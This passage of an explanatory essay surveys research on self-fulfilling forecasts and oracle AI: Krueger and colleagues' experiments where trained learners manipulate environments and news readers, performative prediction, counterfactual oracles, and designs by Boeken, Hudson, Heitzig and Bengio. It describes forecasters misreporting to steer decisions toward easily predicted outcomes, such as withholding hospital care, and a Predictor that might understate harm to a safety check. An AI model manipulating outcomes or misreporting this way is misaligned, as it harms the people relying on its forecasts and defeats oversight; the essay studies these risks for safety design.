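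Adding population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, changed the result. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Many of these learners sacrificed present accuracy, especially in large populations with short intervals. Each learner still used the same short-sighted gradient descent and the same measure of error.

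This fits Demski's argument better than it might seem. Each learner initially had its own copy of the environment, so no rival could benefit from the easier questions it created. When Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among the environments, each one's sacrifice helped whichever learner came next, and manipulation fell almost to the level seen in ordinary training.

The other test was a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point immediately but raised it by a full point in the next round. A learner that maximised only its current reward should always defect, and ordinary training produced learners that did. Population-based training again often led to cooperation, even with an interval of a single round, when it could not have taken later rewards into account. Krueger and colleagues suspected that it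 was picking up a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so gets a higher reward. Rotation reduced cooperation here as well, though in one setting with ten learners they still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

To check this explanation, the researchers used a single Q-learner, which estimates the reward for each action from past experience, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, which made cooperation look better than it was. Setting a learner to ignore future rewards is evidently not enough to make it act myopically, even when the game has only two moves and the learner has no inner optimizer.

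Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where a small neural network tried to predict users' clicks. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the site less. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the network's accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed the audience faster and changed readers' interests more overall. It caused larger changes only among learners with at least 60% accuracy, and smaller changes among those below that level. Rotation did not help here. The researchers built the effect on readers into the simulation, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much real news sites change their audiences. But it suggests that a method can look safe while its learners are weak and become manipulative as they improve.

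No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested language models whose forecasts affect the outcomes they are scored on. The model in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), like most of the forecasters in the previous section, learned only from questions that had already been resolved.

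## What later research made of the problem

### What researchers took from Demski

After 2019 several researchers proved theorems about the story's problem, but the texts that plainly respond to the story are forum posts such as Maxwell's and Sempere's. Treutlein and Hudson wrote a post that cites Demski's 2019 writing for the idea of a stop-gradient, which is closer to the argument of *Partial Agency* than to the story's plot. Hubinger, who had discussed the story with Demski, mentored them while they wrote it. All three co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 study of how to use predictive AI safely.

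Two other papers draw on different sources and do not cite Demski. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, traces the worry about oracles to a paper that Armstrong and O'Rorke published in 2017, two years before the story. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, goes back to Morgenstern and the economists who answered him.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

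Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately, and in 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named it performative prediction. Treutlein and Hudson thanked Alexander Pan in their second post on score-maximizing oracles for bringing this literature to their attention. Most of their results turned out to have counterparts in it.

Research on performative prediction covers any model whose use changes the data. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which developers fit a model and deploying it then shifts the data. An oracle is a special case in which the model is just a forecast probability.

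The field's two main notions fit the two kinds of predictor in the previous sections. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q. A forecast p* is *performatively stable* if p = p* maximizes

S(p, f(p*)),

and *performatively optimal* if p = p* maximizes

S(p, f(p)).

The first expression holds the true probability at f(p*) while we compare forecasts, as a stop-gradient would. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) puts this informally, saying that the data a stable predictor brings about cannot refute its optimality. The second expression compares each forecast with the outcome that forecast would cause.

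Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f. If the true probability is f(p*), the best forecast is f(p*), so p* is best only if p* = f(p*). The drifting predictor can therefore settle only at a stable forecast, while the score-maximizing one picks an optimal forecast. For the first bank, 20% and 95% are both stable, but only 95% is optimal under the quadratic rule. For the ballot measure, 60% is stable and 65% is optimal.

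The word "stable" can mislead here. The middle fixed point of the smoothed first bank is also performatively stable, even though training moves away from it.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's remedy is the *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how a subsystem occasionally causes an "erasure event" and hides the oracle's answer from its users. The oracle learns to give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody saw it.

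Suppose the first bank has a 20% risk of failure when there is no forecast. An oracle that answers 95% could cause a panic, but it would gain nothing from this because it is scored only on answers the depositors never see. Answering 95% has an expected quadratic penalty of about 0.72, compared with 0.16 for answering 20%.

The oracle still answers when people are listening, and its answer may then be wrong. Suppose the second bank has a 90% risk of failing without a forecast. The oracle says 90%, the government rescues the bank and the risk falls to 10%. This is a success for someone who wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that we want predictions about future risks to be self-defeating.

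Heitzig objects that once people have read the answer, it no longer describes the world they are in. In his main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. With no answer, her chance is 40%. If the oracle announces 40%, everyone works and invests a little less, and the chance falls to about 31%. The objection is strong if she wants to know her prospects now, but it matters less in the bank example, where the question is what will happen if the government does nothing.

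In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) considered asking a model to predict a world in which nobody sees its predictions. But another AI in that world might anticipate what the model would have said and act on it, so its predictions would still affect that world indirectly. They concluded that, for this to work, the imagined world probably has to contain no powerful AI at all, which may make it very different from the one the users live in.

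### Forecasting each response separately

A forecaster can also give a separate forecast for each way people might respond. For the second bank, it could put the risk at 90% without a rescue and 10% with one. Both numbers stay correct after publication, even though no single forecast could.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when this is possible. The response has to *separate* the forecast from the outcome, meaning that once we know the response, knowing the forecast doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. A rescue separates them if the forecast affects the bank only through the government's decision. If the forecast also frightens depositors, the forecaster has to include their behaviour among the conditions. They proved that if all we know is which variables can affect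 which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when the conditions separate the forecast from the outcome.

A forecaster can still lie to influence which response people choose. Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the hospital asks for a single number, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%. That is just low enough to prevent the extra care, so the patients' risk stays at 90%.

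Asking the forecaster for two numbers, the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it, doesn't solve this. If the forecaster honestly reports 20% with extra care and 90% without, the hospital provides the care and the expected quadratic penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster instead says that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it and the expected penalty falls to 0.09, because the outcome is easier to predict when the risk is 90% than when it is 20%. Nobody discovers the lie, because these patients never get the extra care.

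Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent such problems in general, even when, given the conditions, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome. The proof uses the fact that a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can outscore a perfect forecast of a hard one. Under the quadratic rule, announcing 80% for an event with a 90% chance brings an average penalty of 0.10, while correctly announcing 50% for a coin flip brings a penalty of 0.25. A decision-maker might pick the coin flip whenever the forecasts are close to the truth, and the easier event only if the forecaster understates its chance by ten points. The forecaster then scores better by understating it, so even the forecast for the chosen option is wrong.

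Their first solution requires knowing how the decision-maker chooses and what they value. The forecaster's reward is the decision-maker's resulting benefit plus a smaller bonus for accuracy. In the hospital, this could be one point if the patient survives and up to half a point for accuracy. Recommending extra care earns at least 0.8 points on average, since 80% of the patients survive. Persuading the hospital not to provide it earns at most 0.6 on average, 0.1 for survival and 0.5 for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the gap in expected benefit between any two options. Someone has to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers difficult in general. The scheme also gives the forecaster a reason to prefer some outcomes over others, which oracle designs were meant to avoid.

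The second solution removes the reward for predictable outcomes. Steering toward an easy event lowers the uncertainty term of the quadratic penalty, q(1 − q), so Boeken and colleagues score only the other term, the squared error (p − q)². Since nobody knows q, they estimate the error from n outcomes that followed the same forecast and the same response. If the event happened in a fraction r of these cases, the estimate is

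(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce, so the estimate is right on average with as few as two outcomes. This could work for a hospital with many similar patients, but a bank fails only once. If we could repeat the vote, 60% would be the best forecast for the ballot measure under the same score. For the first bank, 20% and 95% would tie, because both have an error of zero.

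### Making forecasters compete

In Hudson's solution, two or more forecasters predict the result of every option, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. If one forecaster steers the decision toward an event that is easy to predict, the others' scores rise too, which cancels the benefit. The method doesn't require the decision-maker to put a value on each outcome or repeat the event.

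Suppose two forecasters both tell the hospital that extra care would raise the risk of death to 95%. Their scores are equal, so each nets zero. If one switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital provides the care, because under Hudson's main decision rule it acts on the most favourable forecast for each option. The honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.16 and the other's is about 0.72, so the honest forecaster nets about 0.56. Hudson proved that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing its answer alone, the decision-maker chooses the option they would choose if they knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule can guarantee this for every set of preferences.

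The options have to be detailed, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence what they order there. Long lists of options are manageable, though. The decision-maker can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half is better, so a million options would take about 20 comparisons.

A relative score also brings back the economist's worry about traders with private information. Hudson's theorems exclude such traders by assuming that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can gain by steering the decision. Suppose both forecasters know that treatment A works 80% of the time, but only the first knows that B works 70% of the time, and the second believes B works 30% of the time. The first can announce 81% for B, so that the hospital chooses it. The first is then penalized about 0.01 for its error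 and the second 0.16, and the patients get the worse treatment. The theorems also treat the probabilities under each option as fixed, so they don't cover anyone who can secretly change the outcome, such as an assassin.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually picked the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately set up the training to give the forecasting model credit for influencing that choice.

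Without competition, the model became very accurate about the actions chosen, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's benefit levelled off early. When the model competed against a copy of itself, both kinds of accuracy improved and the benefit kept rising. Results were similar whether the copy gave identical forecasts or slightly different ones, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the network.

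In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it did. These results suggest that the method tolerates small random disagreements. The experiments didn't include a forecaster with a lasting secret advantage, and Hudson leaves forecasters with different information to future work.

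### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why people ask for them, but he wants to stop the oracle from choosing among self-fulfilling answers. In the startup example, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. The 80% forecast is unstable, because a slightly lower forecast leads toward 10% and a slightly higher one toward 90%. Any choice among the three is a decision about the founder's future that she did not ask the oracle to make.

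Heitzig's oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities. He requires the set to contain exactly the chances that could result if people adopted any part of it and acted on that part. A weaker rule would require only that the true chance, once the set is public, lies somewhere inside it. The full range from 0% to 100% always meets that rule, and 10% alone and 90% alone meet it too, so the oracle would still have to choose.

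Several sets may meet this condition, but the oracle has no choice among them because it must report the smallest, called the *least fixed point*. The procedure for finding it starts with the chance if the oracle says nothing, 40% for the startup. The next step adds the chance that would follow from announcing 40%, about 31%. The process then adds the chances that would follow from announcing 31%, or both numbers together, and continues until nothing new appears. In some cases this takes infinitely many steps, and the set must then also include the values the process approaches. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, because adding numbers to a set can only add possible reactions.

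For the first bank, whose risk without a forecast is 20%, the process stops immediately and the oracle reports 20%. If nervous depositors had already pushed that risk to 60%, announcing 60% would raise it to 95%, so the oracle would report both numbers, or the range between them. It would leave out 20%, even though that forecast would also come true if announced and might save the bank. The rule is neutral about outcomes, but it favours whichever self-fulfilling forecast people were already heading toward.

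The startup's set has the same bias. It contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%, but not 80% or 90%. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use to the founder. Even a question with only one self-fulfilling answer can get a wide range. If the ballot measure has a 50% chance of passing without a forecast, the interval version of the rule gives 50% to 60%, although 60% alone would be accurate.

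Sets are also hard to score, because ordinary proper scoring rules are made for single probabilities. Heitzig avoids this by having a neural network predict the single probability that would follow from each possible report, while a separate search uses these predictions to build the set. Developers can then score the network with ordinary rules, provided that training doesn't reward it for the result of the search. But developers only observe what follows from the report actually made, and Heitzig leaves open how the network should learn what would follow from the others.

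### Predictions in the Scientist AI program

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are designing a *Scientist AI*, a system meant to explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. Their first approach to forecasts that can affect what they predict was close to the counterfactual oracle. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed asking how likely an event would be if the AI's answer had no effect, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. They warned that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, any probability could appear valid, which could be a problem for questions about a world without powerful AI. They also suggested having a second copy of the AI check whether revealing the first one's answer might cause harm.

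In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead have the system predict its own influence. Their Predictor must be able to estimate how likely an event would be if the system announced a given forecast, which is in effect the reaction function. To train this ability, they suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

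The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers must not reward it for the effects of its answers. They also must not choose between trained versions by how accurate they are after release, because that could favour a version that made the world easier to predict. Events after release can be included in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

A separate program, the Scaffold, chooses what to announce. It searches for forecasts that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effects of announcing them. For the first bank, it would find 20% and 95%. It then has to choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as lower predicted harm, which here favors 20%. If no forecast is consistent, as with the second bank, it can announce the one with the smallest error. That would be 50%, which is still 40 points too high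 because announcing it triggers the rescue.

The Scaffold also withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would make a specified harm too much more likely than giving no answer would. This check depends on honest estimates, and an inner optimizer might understate the harm. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They consider the share of Predictors that are dangerous at each level of accuracy before training. The limit is the largest of these shares multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase it. If that share were one in a million and training could increase it at most a thousandfold, the limit would be one in a thousand.

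The proof is short, and its usefulness depends almost entirely on the two numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors or very large ones, and nothing in the training rewards such errors. They offer no measurements, and the limit does not cover harm from ordinary mistakes.

Heitzig proposes his rule as a way for the Scaffold to choose among consistent forecasts. His neural network would serve as the Predictor, and the Scaffold would search for the smallest set. The Scaffold would then need a way to announce a set, since Bengio and colleagues designed it to announce a single forecast. The two approaches can also produce different forecasts. In the example of the nervous depositors, a Scaffold that prefers less harm would announce 20% and calm them, while one that followed Heitzig's rule would report 60% to 95%.
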